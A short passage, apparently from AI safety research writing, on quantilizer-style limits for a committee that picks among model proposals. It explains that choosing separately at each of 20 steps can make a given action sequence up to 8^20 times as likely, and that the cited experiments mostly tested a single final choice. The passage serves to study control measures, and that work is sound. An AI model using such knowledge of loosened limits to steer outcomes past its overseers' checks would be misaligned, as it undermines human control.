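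As with a quantilizer, the limit loosens quickly if the committee chooses separately at every step of a task. With eight proposals at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions could become up to 8<sup>20</sup> times as likely, an increase of 60 bits. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' theory covers choosing at every step, but their experiments mostly tested a single choice at the end.
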